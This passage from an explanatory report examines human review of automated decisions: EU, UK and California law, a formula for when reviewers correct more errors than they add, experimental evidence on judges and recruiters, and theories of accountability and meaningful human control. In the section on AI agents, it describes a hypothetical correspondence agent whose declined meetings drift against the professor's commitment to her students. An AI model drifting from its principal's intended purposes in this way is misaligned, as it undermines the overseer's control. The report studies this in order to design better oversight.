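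Under the ruling, how the bank's reviewers use the score has legal consequences for the agency as well as the bank. If they almost always follow the score, the agency may have to justify its scoring under Article 22, even though it does not control how they work.

The Digital Omnibus on AI does not change Article 22. In a separate proposal of November 2025, the Commission suggested rewording the article as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also specify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Lenders would then find it easier to automate refusals openly and would have less reason to employ someone just to approve them.

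### Meaningful involvement in the UK and California

The UK has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The regulator, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation can now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people if it tells them about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

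The new law also sets a test for whether human involvement is only a formality. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is revising its guidance to match. Its draft of 31 March, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), will inform a statutory code of practice. According to Chambers, a legal directory, the ICO expects employers to have a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. Someone who only hears complaints afterwards doesn't meet that standard, though hearing them may be one of the required safeguards.

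Many organisations seem to misjudge whether people are meaningfully involved in their decisions. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. In the impact assessment for its draft guidance, the ICO (2026) also mentions that meaningful human involvement is implemented inconsistently. An employer that wrongly believes its recruiters are meaningfully involved has probably not set up the safeguards either.

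California has the most explicit test of the three. Under its privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology, human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Without such a reviewer, the business must notify people in advance, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

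### One credit refusal under each test

In this invented example, a self-employed designer applies for a personal loan. A credit agency's score falls below the lender's cut-off, the lender's software recommends refusal, and an underwriter confirms it. The lender employs two underwriters, Marta and Jonas, who each handle about fifty recommended refusals a day. Each has confirmed 2,985 of the last 3,000, an override rate of 0.5%. Marta looks at the score and spends half a minute on each case, while Jonas spends nine minutes reading the application and the bank statements. They have had the same training, and both are allowed to grant the loan.

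| Rule | What decides the matter | Marta | Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, for the lender | Whether someone able to change the decision considered the relevant data | Fails: the refusal is solely automated | Passes |
| *SCHUFA*, for the credit agency | How strongly the lender draws on the score | The score is very probably a decision in its own right | Uncertain, because refusal still nearly always follows a low score |
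| UK Article 22A | Whether a person was meaningfully involved before the refusal took effect | Fails: the safeguards apply | Passes |
| AI Act Article 26, from December 2027 | Whether the overseer has competence, training, authority and support | May pass on paper | Passes |
| California's regulations | Whether the reviewer can interpret the output, analyses all relevant information and can change the result | Fails, because she analyses nothing except the score | Passes |

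A regulator cannot tell the two underwriters apart by their override rates alone. If the software is right 99.5% of the time, even a careful reviewer will confirm almost everything, so the regulator would need other evidence, such as records of which documents each underwriter opened. But in the *SCHUFA* row, the agreement rate itself counts against the agency, no matter how carefully Jonas reads.

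The refusal can be lawful despite Marta's failure. In the EU, the lender can rely on an exception such as consent, and in the UK it can go ahead if the safeguards are in place. But the lender breaks the law if it treats her click as a human decision and so gives the designer no way to obtain human intervention. Sending the designer's objection back to Marta for another half-minute review would not fix this.

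Marta is most likely to pass the AI Act's test, because Article 26 concerns her qualifications and position more than what she does with each file. The lender is most likely to fall short on the "support" it must give her, especially if its targets leave her no time to read. Article 26 does not apply if the lender installed the system before December 2027 and nobody has significantly changed the design since.

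In California, the result in the table mostly does not apply to a personal loan, because the state's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies instead. It requires the lender to give the specific reasons for a refusal, at least on request, but does not require a human reviewer. Under the regulation that implements the act, "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not an adequate reason. Marta's approval does not help the lender meet the requirement to give reasons, and a lender whose software reports the true reasons could meet it without either underwriter.

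## Estimating whether review will correct more errors than it adds

Jonas, the careful underwriter in the loan example, satisfies nearly every legal test, but none of them depends on whether the 15 refusals he overturned were mistakes. If most of those refusals were sound, the lender would have made fewer errors without him. An organisation that relies on review for accuracy therefore has to estimate how many errors its reviewers correct and how many they add. The most demanding form of effective oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe is synergy, in which the overseer intervenes on bad output and leaves good output alone.

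### The break-even error rate

Review is a detection task in which the reviewer looks for the few wrong recommendations among mostly correct ones. Three rates describe the outcome. The error rate, e, is the share of AI recommendations that are wrong. The catch rate, h, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes.

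After review, the remaining errors are the wrong recommendations she missed plus the correct ones she spoiled. Per case, that comes to:

errors after review = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the figure would simply be e. Review therefore reduces errors only if the share she puts right, eh, is larger than the share she spoils, (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives the break-even point:

review helps only if e > f / (h + f)

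Suppose the benefits office decides 10,000 claims a month and its caseworkers check every recommendation. The software is wrong in 5% of cases, and the caseworkers catch 40% of its errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct recommendations. They miss 300 of the 500 errors and add 190 by overriding correct recommendations. That leaves 490 errors, ten fewer than without review. The break-even error rate for these caseworkers is about 4.8%, just below the software's 5%.

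Suppose the supplier improves the software, and its error rate falls to 2%. The same caseworkers, reviewing as accurately as before, then raise the number of errors from 200 to 316.

| AI error rate | Errors without review | Missed by caseworkers | Added by caseworkers | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 180 | 780 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 490 |
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 196 | 316 |
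| 1% | 100 | 60 | 198 | 258 |

A false override rate of 2% can add many errors because it applies to almost all the claims, whereas the catch rate applies to only a few hundred. An equivalent rule for yes-or-no decisions, which is easier to remember, is that review reduces errors when more than half of the overrides are right. At an error rate of 5%, 200 of the caseworkers' 390 overrides are right, but at an error rate of 2%, only 80 of 276 are.

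The formula also shows how good a reviewer has to be. When the software is wrong 5% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a correct one. At 2% the figure is 49, and at 1% it is 99. The caseworkers in the example are 20 times as likely. A reviewer who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones changes both at the same rate, so she helps only if the software is wrong more than half the time.

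Telling caseworkers to be more suspicious may not help, because suspicion tends to raise both rates. If they caught 60% of errors but wrongly changed 5% of correct recommendations, the office would end up with 675 errors at the original 5% error rate, compared with 500 without review. They need a better way of telling the two kinds of case apart, such as seeing the employer's letter. (A later section deals with why reviewers miss errors that are in front of them.)

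The two rates also change when the software changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, distinguish the effect of first seeing an algorithm's advice from the effect of getting used to it. People may come to follow the advice too readily, grow tired of alerts, or learn when to trust it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with such changes. A short pilot can therefore give the wrong rates for a system that staff will use for years.

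Caseworkers who learn that the improved software is usually right might override it less, which would lower both rates. If they caught 20% of errors and wrongly changed 0.5% of correct recommendations, the office would have 209 errors, far fewer than 316 but still slightly more than the 200 the software would make alone.

### Adding the cost of each mistake and of the review

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad. Refusing housing support to someone who qualifies may cost them their home, while granting it to someone who doesn't costs the office money. Let M be the average cost of leaving a wrong recommendation in place, V the average cost of a false override, and r the cost of reviewing one case. Review is then worth having if:

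ehM > (1 − e)fV + r

Suppose most of the software's errors are refusals of eligible claimants, which cost €2,000 on average, while most false overrides grant support wrongly, which costs €500 on average. Ten minutes of a caseworker's time costs €5. With the improved software, the caseworkers' 80 corrections are worth €160,000 a month. Their 196 false overrides cost €98,000 and their time costs €50,000, so review saves a net €12,000 a month even though it increases the number of errors. The break-even error rate falls to about 1.9%.

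Review can also cost more than it saves. If both mistakes cost €2,000 and the software is wrong 5% of the time, review prevents ten errors, which saves €20,000, but takes €50,000 of staff time.

These conclusions depend heavily on the price the office puts on a wrongful refusal, which is a judgement about what it owes to claimants. It should settle that price before it measures its reviewers. Otherwise it can choose whichever figure justifies the arrangement it already has. An office that doesn't want to put a price on losing a home can instead calculate how much worse missing an error must be than a false override for review to be justified. At an error rate of 2%, and leaving staff time aside, it must be at least 2.45 times as bad.

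### What experiments have found

Most experiments do not report catch rates and false override rates, but some compare people, AI systems and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

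The experiments are more useful for designing oversight when split by whether the person or the AI system did better alone. Adding a person made performance worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54), but the combination beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46). Organisations often adopt software because they expect it to outperform their staff, which puts them in the first group. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, reports that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022–23.

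The newest comparison again shows a loss, this time with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the results, following a protocol that the researchers had registered in advance. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Without the outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20. The larger loss in 2026 does not show that teams are getting worse, because the two analyses cover different studies and their margins of error overlap.

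Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI system working alone. The rest can show that a caseworker does better with the software, but not whether the software alone would do better still. An office that reads only studies without this measurement could easily conclude that review improves on the software's accuracy, which those studies did not test.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) compared the accuracy of people who saw a risk score with the accuracy of the score alone in the context of bail decisions. They asked 554 people recruited online to predict whether defendants would be arrested or miss their court date if released before trial. Each participant judged 25 real defendants whose outcomes were on record, and earned more for accurate predictions. Some participants also saw a risk score from a machine-learning model. Those who saw the score still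 predicted less accurately than the score alone, and the more confident participants tended to do worse.

Participants also used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. When the defendant was Black, the score was 25.9% more influential in raising their predictions, and they were 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score indicated. A model can therefore look fair when tested alone but contribute to unfair decisions once people use it.

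Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports a second set of experiments, on bail and lending, in which they varied how they presented the advice. Almost every version made people more accurate than they were unaided, but none led them to adjust their reliance to how well the model was performing, which they must be able to do to keep the false override rate low.

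Even accurate prediction may not be enough for good decisions. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) point out that many public decisions require officials to weigh risk against other aims. A risk score might draw so much attention to risk that officials neglect those aims.

### Judges and recruiters

Green and Chen's participants were laypeople, and professionals might do better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

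Evaluating these overrides is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on the court assigning judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases showed how such defendants behave when free. From this the researchers estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. They matched the release rates so that they would not mistake a lenient judge for an inaccurate one.

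On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than releasing the same share of defendants at random. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% reoffended or missed court, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. The other 10% of judges were more accurate than the algorithm, and the better judges generally also treated white and non-white defendants more equally.

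This is strong evidence about real overrides, but conditions in the court were poor for human judgement. Judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. A sentencing judge has several legitimate aims, so a similar comparison of sentencing decisions would be much harder to interpret.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality,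 and the third had a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally often. They slightly favoured women when deciding without AI, discriminated against women when using the generic system, and showed no gender gap when using the fair one. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality, and participants' own preferences affected their choices just as much with AI as without it. In follow-up interviews, some said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

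Discriminatory advice influenced the participants, but they often overrode the systems. Even when a system clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system, since they did not reliably identify which advice to reject.

This experiment also shows why an office has to define an error before counting errors. In the banking task, the generic model was correct for 91.7% of applicants and the fair model for 84.5%. An overseer who overrides the model to correct for gender bias may be adding errors if an error means failing to predict who will repay, but the same overrides are corrections if an error means treating equally qualified applicants differently.

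### When a person and an AI system do better together

Researchers call it "complementarity" when a person and an AI system together perform better than either does alone. For this to happen, the person must have information that the system lacks, or at least make different errors, and must know when to rely on herself and when to rely on the system. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) represents these conditions with two quantities: how closely the person's errors coincide with the system's, and how well people can sense their own accuracy.

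Suppose that out of 1,000 claims the software gets 50 wrong and a caseworker deciding alone gets 80 wrong. If her 80 errors include all of the software's 50, choosing between their answers cannot bring the total below 50. If they share only 10 errors, they disagree on 110 claims, and someone who always chose the right answer on those claims would make only 10 errors.

But if the caseworker settled those 110 disagreements by tossing a coin, she would expect 65 errors, more than the software makes alone. Always siding with the software would settle 70 of them correctly, or 64%, so her review reduces errors only if she settles more than 70 correctly. A person who always insists on her own answer is no more accurate than she would be without the software. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives a hypothetical example of software that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, overseen by doctors who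 diagnose 80% correctly. If the doctors overruled the software whenever they disagreed with it, accuracy would fall to 80%.

Two results in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues show how much judgement can matter. The same experimenters used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI system that was 73% accurate on both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they made the AI's results worse. When classifying pictures of birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. A likely explanation is that people who know birds can also tell when the system is wrong.

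The bail study suggests that extra information helped only the judges who could tell which of it was relevant. Better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed them, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm used. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

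The recruiters and bankers had no such advantage, because Gaudeul and colleagues gave them the same applicant details as the generic AI system. No AI system had details that the participants lacked. Participants said that their value lay in assessing an applicant's particular situation, but they had no chance to do so in the experiment.

Some teams do achieve complementarity. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed simulated stock with advice from a conventional optimisation program. When a language model worked on that advice before a person made the final decision, the team scored about 10% higher than the person or the model, whichever did better without the other.

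Dividing the work between a person and an AI may be more promising than having the person recheck everything the AI does. In the 2026 analysis, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better, although the comparison can't show that the division was the cause. In the benefits office, the software could add up the payments while the caseworker reads the letters that explain them. She would then contribute something the software does badly and have no reason to change its arithmetic.

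### What the averages hide

An overall catch rate can hide how well reviewers catch the most harmful errors. Suppose five of the improved software's 200 monthly errors would each leave a family homeless, and caseworkers catch four of those five and 76 of the other 195. Their overall catch rate is still 40%, and total errors still rise to 316. But if each of the five does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary error, and each false override does only as much harm as an ordinary error, review cuts total harm by about 40%.

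An office can't assume that its caseworkers will be so good at catching severe errors, because these are rare and caseworkers have the least practice with rare cases. A small trial won't show whether they are, since at a rate of five severe errors in 10,000 claims, a pilot of 500 claims would most likely contain none.

Averages over time can also mislead. Suppose a faulty update raises the software's error rate to 15% for one month, and the rate is 2% for the rest of the year. The caseworkers would prevent 430 errors in the faulty month but add 1,276 over the other eleven months. Protection against sudden failure is a good reason to have people check the software, but checking a random sample would provide much of that protection with far less work. In a sample of 200 claims, a jump from about four errors to about thirty would be hard to miss.

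Differences between reviewers may matter most. Suppose ten caseworkers each handle 1,000 claims a month with the improved software. Nine of them catch 36% of errors and wrongly change 2.2% of correct recommendations. The tenth catches 76% and wrongly changes only 0.2%. Their average rates are still 40% and 2%, but the tenth caseworker cuts the errors in her share of the claims from 20 to about 7, while each of the others raises them from 20 to about 34. If the office kept her review and let the software decide the rest, it would have about 187 errors a month, fewer than if caseworkers reviewed all the claims or none of them.

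Identifying a reviewer who corrects more errors than she adds is harder than doing the calculation. In the bail study, neither experience nor how often a judge overrode the algorithm predicted who would do well. The only characteristic that predicted performance was a background in law enforcement, and judges with that background were less likely to be among the better ones. Skill did persist, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. But even with hundreds of cases for the typical judge, the researchers could estimate the share of good judges more reliably than they could identify them. Each caseworker in the example meets only about 20 software errors a month, so the office would need many months of ordinary claims, or known errors planted among them, to learn which staff to rely on.

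## Making sure someone can answer for the decision

If the benefits office kept only its best reviewer and let the software decide the remaining claims, about 187 errors a month would still get through, and some would leave families without housing support. Those families would want to know why the office refused them, who will bear the consequences, and who can reverse the refusal. People use "accountability" for all three, which makes it easy to provide one and claim to have provided the others.

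In the case of the claimant whose March payment covered three months of arrears, the caseworker who signed the refusal may be able to explain it. The office, as the caseworker's employer, would normally pay any compensation, and the person with the power to reverse the refusal may be an appeals officer who has never seen the file. Dividing the work like this is reasonable if the claimant can reach everyone involved. If the office only prints the caseworker's name on the letter, the claimant knows whom to blame but not how to get compensation or a reversal.

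Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that owing an explanation also differs from deserving blame. A person who owes an explanation can justify the decision by showing that it was right, or excuse it by admitting that it was wrong and showing why it would be unfair to blame her. Blame is appropriate only if she can do neither. The caseworker has a fair excuse, because the summary left out the employer's letter. But in giving that excuse she admits that the claimant should have had the money, and her excuse doesn't help the claimant unless somebody can reopen the claim.

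### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that when a learning system causes harm, it may not be fair to blame anyone. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A machine that keeps learning comes to behave in ways its maker and operator cannot predict, so on his view neither is morally responsible or liable for what it does. He thought society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He argued that if a robot weapon commits a war crime, the programmer did not foresee it, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the robot would be pointless.

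*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible. It distinguishes such a gap from two more ordinary problems. One is not knowing who is responsible, as when someone steps in chewing gum and never finds out who dropped it. The other is working out each person's share when several people are responsible. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, the causes included doors left open, a check that nobody made and faults in the ship's design. A supplier designed the summary, a manager set the workload and a caseworker clicked, so the refused claim looks much more like the ferry case than a responsibility gap.

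The main reply to Matthias is that people can be held responsible for an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when she crashes, but she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot predict the result but still has to answer for using a coin. Similarly, the office cannot know which claims its software will misread, but if tests show an error rate of 2%, it knows that the software will misread some. It can decide in advance who sets the acceptable error rate, who monitors it and who compensates the people harmed by the errors.

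That covers foreseeable kinds of harm. Baum and colleagues go further and defend "strict moral answerability", under which the person in charge owes an explanation for a harm within her role even if she did everything right. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that someone who had no chance to respond to the reasons against a harm has nothing to answer for. Baum and colleagues reply, drawing on Kiener's earlier work, that she had that chance beforehand, when she could take precautions against harms of that type. Strict answerability gives the claimant someone to question, but it does not make it fair to blame that person or settle who pays compensation.

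### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is the best-developed attempt to arrange responsibility in advance. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on the subject. It expressed a demand that people, not computers, remain in control of and morally responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Delegates could agree on the phrase without agreeing on what made control meaningful.

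*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out a theory of what such control requires. A person can be present without being in control, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. The theory draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Applied to a system of people and machines, this view gives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

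**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. This means that the system's behaviour would be different if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies. It was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

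The benefits office can test for tracking by running the arrears claim through the software twice, once with the employer's letter in the file and once without. If the recommendation is the same both times, the software does not respond to the reason that should decide the case. The office can then repeat the test with the caseworker included. If she would grant the claim on seeing the letter, but the screen never shows it to her, the software and caseworker together also fail the test.

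**Tracing** requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to appreciate their own moral responsibility for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before the flight, she should check that the cockpit will let her do her duty in an emergency. If she neglects the check and later finds herself locked in, her responsibility traces back to that failure. But she also has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if they let her down, responsibility traces back to them. Designers therefore have a duty to make the user's check possible.

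On this account, approving every decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to keep control. A system under human control can still be a bad one. An office that deliberately set its software to refuse eligible people could meet both conditions, although it would be clear who was to blame.

### From philosophy to design

Neither condition is specific enough for an engineer to build from. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) derives four properties that are more practical and illustrates them with an invented hiring system. Applicants record video answers, and software scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The software was trained on current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores.

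The first property is an explicit moral domain, a statement of where the system ought to operate as well as where it can. The employer would have to decide whether software should judge people by their faces at all. Second, people and software need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. If "creativity" means one thing to the employer, another to the applicant and a third in the software, nobody can use the score properly.

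The third property is that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability. A hiring manager who signs off on recommendations without assessing any candidates has authority she lacks the ability to use. Finally, there must be links between what the system does and what people decided. Whoever sets the pass mark should know at the time that they are making a moral decision, and someone investigating a rejection should be able to find out who set the pass mark and who chose the training interviews.

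The four properties are a checklist that researchers from several disciplines brainstormed, and it still needs testing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider each property necessary, but they do not claim that the four together are enough, and they set no threshold for any of them. The rule about power is the most useful for an office because the office can check it against a job description and a timesheet.

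### Trying to measure control

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) turned three of the properties into questions for drivers. Twenty-four people drove a simulated car that steered itself past slower traffic. In every automated trial, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. In one mode, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together. In the other, the automation stopped steering when the driver pushed the wheel hard enough. After each trial, drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they felt in control, responsible and understood by the car.

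The researchers had predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt, and confirmed one: drivers who fought the steering more felt less understood by the car. The car was following a recorded path, so it could not have understood anyone. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported feeling more in control.

The study had 24 participants, all from one university's community, so it could easily have missed real links, and George and colleagues present it mainly as a trial of their method. Still, it is a reason not to rely on staff surveys, because caseworkers who say they feel in control of the benefits software may just find it pleasant to use.

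### Reworking the idea for AI agents

An AI agent may take dozens of actions an hour, and approving each one would remove most of the benefit of having it. Baum and colleagues therefore have the person in charge exercise control before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, what it must weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards, she inspects what it did and revises the agenda.

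Their example is an agent that handles a professor's correspondence. Each meeting it declines may be easy to defend, because the slot was taken or the request came late. But over a week it might turn away mostly students, who tend to ask at short notice. It would then have responded to the immediate reasons but missed a more distant one, the professor's commitment to supervising her students.

This division of the work also shows who must answer when something goes wrong. If the professor never mentioned students, or never looked at the week's pattern, the failure is hers. If she gave a clear instruction and the software could not represent or did not follow it, the provider must answer. Both can be fully answerable for the same harm, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's. Baum and colleagues accept that agendas and inspection records could become a ritual that creates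 an illusion of control. They also argue that if current technology cannot meet their conditions for high-risk agents, organisations should postpone using such agents. Their account is philosophical and covers one person in charge of one or more agents, so it does not yet fit an agent that serves a whole department.

### Whose reasons, and how much understanding

Critics have focused most on whose reasons a system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that they be human reasons, which may belong to an operator, a designer or a legislator. In the benefits office, a manager may want to cut spending while the law requires that eligible people be paid. Software tuned to the manager's target would still meet the requirement, because it would track the manager's reasons.

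Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve an ambiguity in the theory about which reasons a system should track. As Baum and colleagues report his argument, it should track the reasons that count for or against an action, whether or not they motivate the person in charge. But such reasons may apply to everyone, and then tracking them does not show who in particular is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that reasons apply to particular people through their roles. Confidentiality may matter to everybody, but it binds the professor as a member of her institution. This reply works well in a public office, where statutes and job descriptions define the roles, but it helps less when people disagree about what a role requires.

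The other difficulty is deciding how much understanding tracing requires. Nobody can predict everything a machine-learning system will do, so requiring complete understanding would rule out most of them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say that a person needs to know enough to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it. How much that is depends on the setting. This is sensible, though it lets an organisation set its own standard. The benefits office could make the standard stricter by asking the named person how the software treats arrears, and what she would do if she suspected that it had misread arrears in a hundred cases.

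Governments have not settled these questions for weapons either. In 2023 the states in the UN talks asked a group of experts to work out, by consensus, elements of a possible agreement in time for a 2026 review conference. Liu and Xu found broad support for meaningful human control as an ideal but no universally accepted definition, and the United States objects that the term is subjective. Suppliers and armed forces can also disagree about who sets the limits. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026, a month after a court in California found a parallel one unconstitutional, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the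 law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### Checking the person whose name is on the file

An office that has to name someone to answer for a decision will find Sterz and colleagues' conditions easier to apply than tracking and tracing. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if she has causal power over it or its effects, access to the relevant knowledge, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The first three also make her morally responsible. A person can meet the conditions to different degrees. Sterz and colleagues derive them by argument and don't test them on working reviewers.

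In an invented example, a caseworker must review 280 recommended refusals in a seven-hour day, which gives her 90 seconds for each. Reading a full file takes nine minutes, and filling in the form required to override a recommendation takes four.

| Condition | What to ask | The caseworker with 90 seconds and a quota |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can she change the outcome, and does the change take effect? | Yes, but each override uses up the time for nearly three other cases |
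| Access to knowledge | Can she find out that this recommendation is wrong, and what to do about it? | Rarely, because the evidence is in a file she has no time to read |
| Self-control | Can she stay attentive and carry out what she decides? | Doubtful by the 250th similar case |
| Fitting intentions | Does she aim to prevent harm, and does the job let her? | She may, but the quota rewards speed |

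Having to file a report after an override could discourage her further. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people with this requirement may leave a recommendation alone when they doubt they can explain their objection. They also warn of role conflict, which could discourage her too because she has to both clear the queue and protect claimants from it.

She fails the knowledge condition in most cases, so on this account she is not morally responsible for missing the letter on page 31, even though her name is on the refusal. The manager who set the quota knew how long a file takes to read and could have changed the number. Like the pilot, the caseworker still has a duty to report that the job cannot be done as designed, but that duty means little unless someone who can change the quota has to respond.

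Reading all 280 files would take 42 hours and need six caseworkers. The office can hire them, or it can have one caseworker read about a sixth of the files properly and name the manager as answerable for the rest. Having one caseworker sign all 280 is cheaper, but then nobody can vouch for most of the refusals.

### Authority on paper and blame in practice

Economists have a model of this situation. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the right to make a decision, which is formal authority, from effective control over it, which is real authority. A manager who has not studied the options tends to approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes. If the manager informs herself with probability E and the subordinate does so with probability e, the subordinate has real authority with probability:

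(1 − E) × e

The software always has a recommendation, so e is 1. If the caseworker gives most cases 30 seconds, she has time to read 32 of the 280 files in full. That makes E about 0.11, so the software has real authority over the other 89% of cases, though she keeps formal authority over all of them. These figures assume that she learns nothing useful in 30 seconds. They also don't account for who chooses the 32 files. If the software chooses them, it influences those cases too.

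Part of Aghion and Tirole's model does not apply to AI agents. In the model, the subordinate has interests of his own, which a manager can try to align with hers through incentives. Baum and colleagues note that she cannot use incentives this way with an AI agent, and that the danger is that its behaviour will drift away from what she intended.

An executive can also lose real authority over a decision without anyone being at fault. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive who approves the result. At each step an assumption or a doubt may drop out. Hill calls this "qualification attrition", and it can leave the executive without the grounds she would need to justify the decision. The paper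 is theoretical and reports no measurements, but it suggests a simple precaution, which is to require that doubts and missing evidence be passed on with the recommendation at every step, up to the person who signs.

When a decision made this way goes wrong, the person nearest to it tends to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) observes that it can also keep a faulty system in use, because once the operator has been blamed, there seems to be nothing else to fix.

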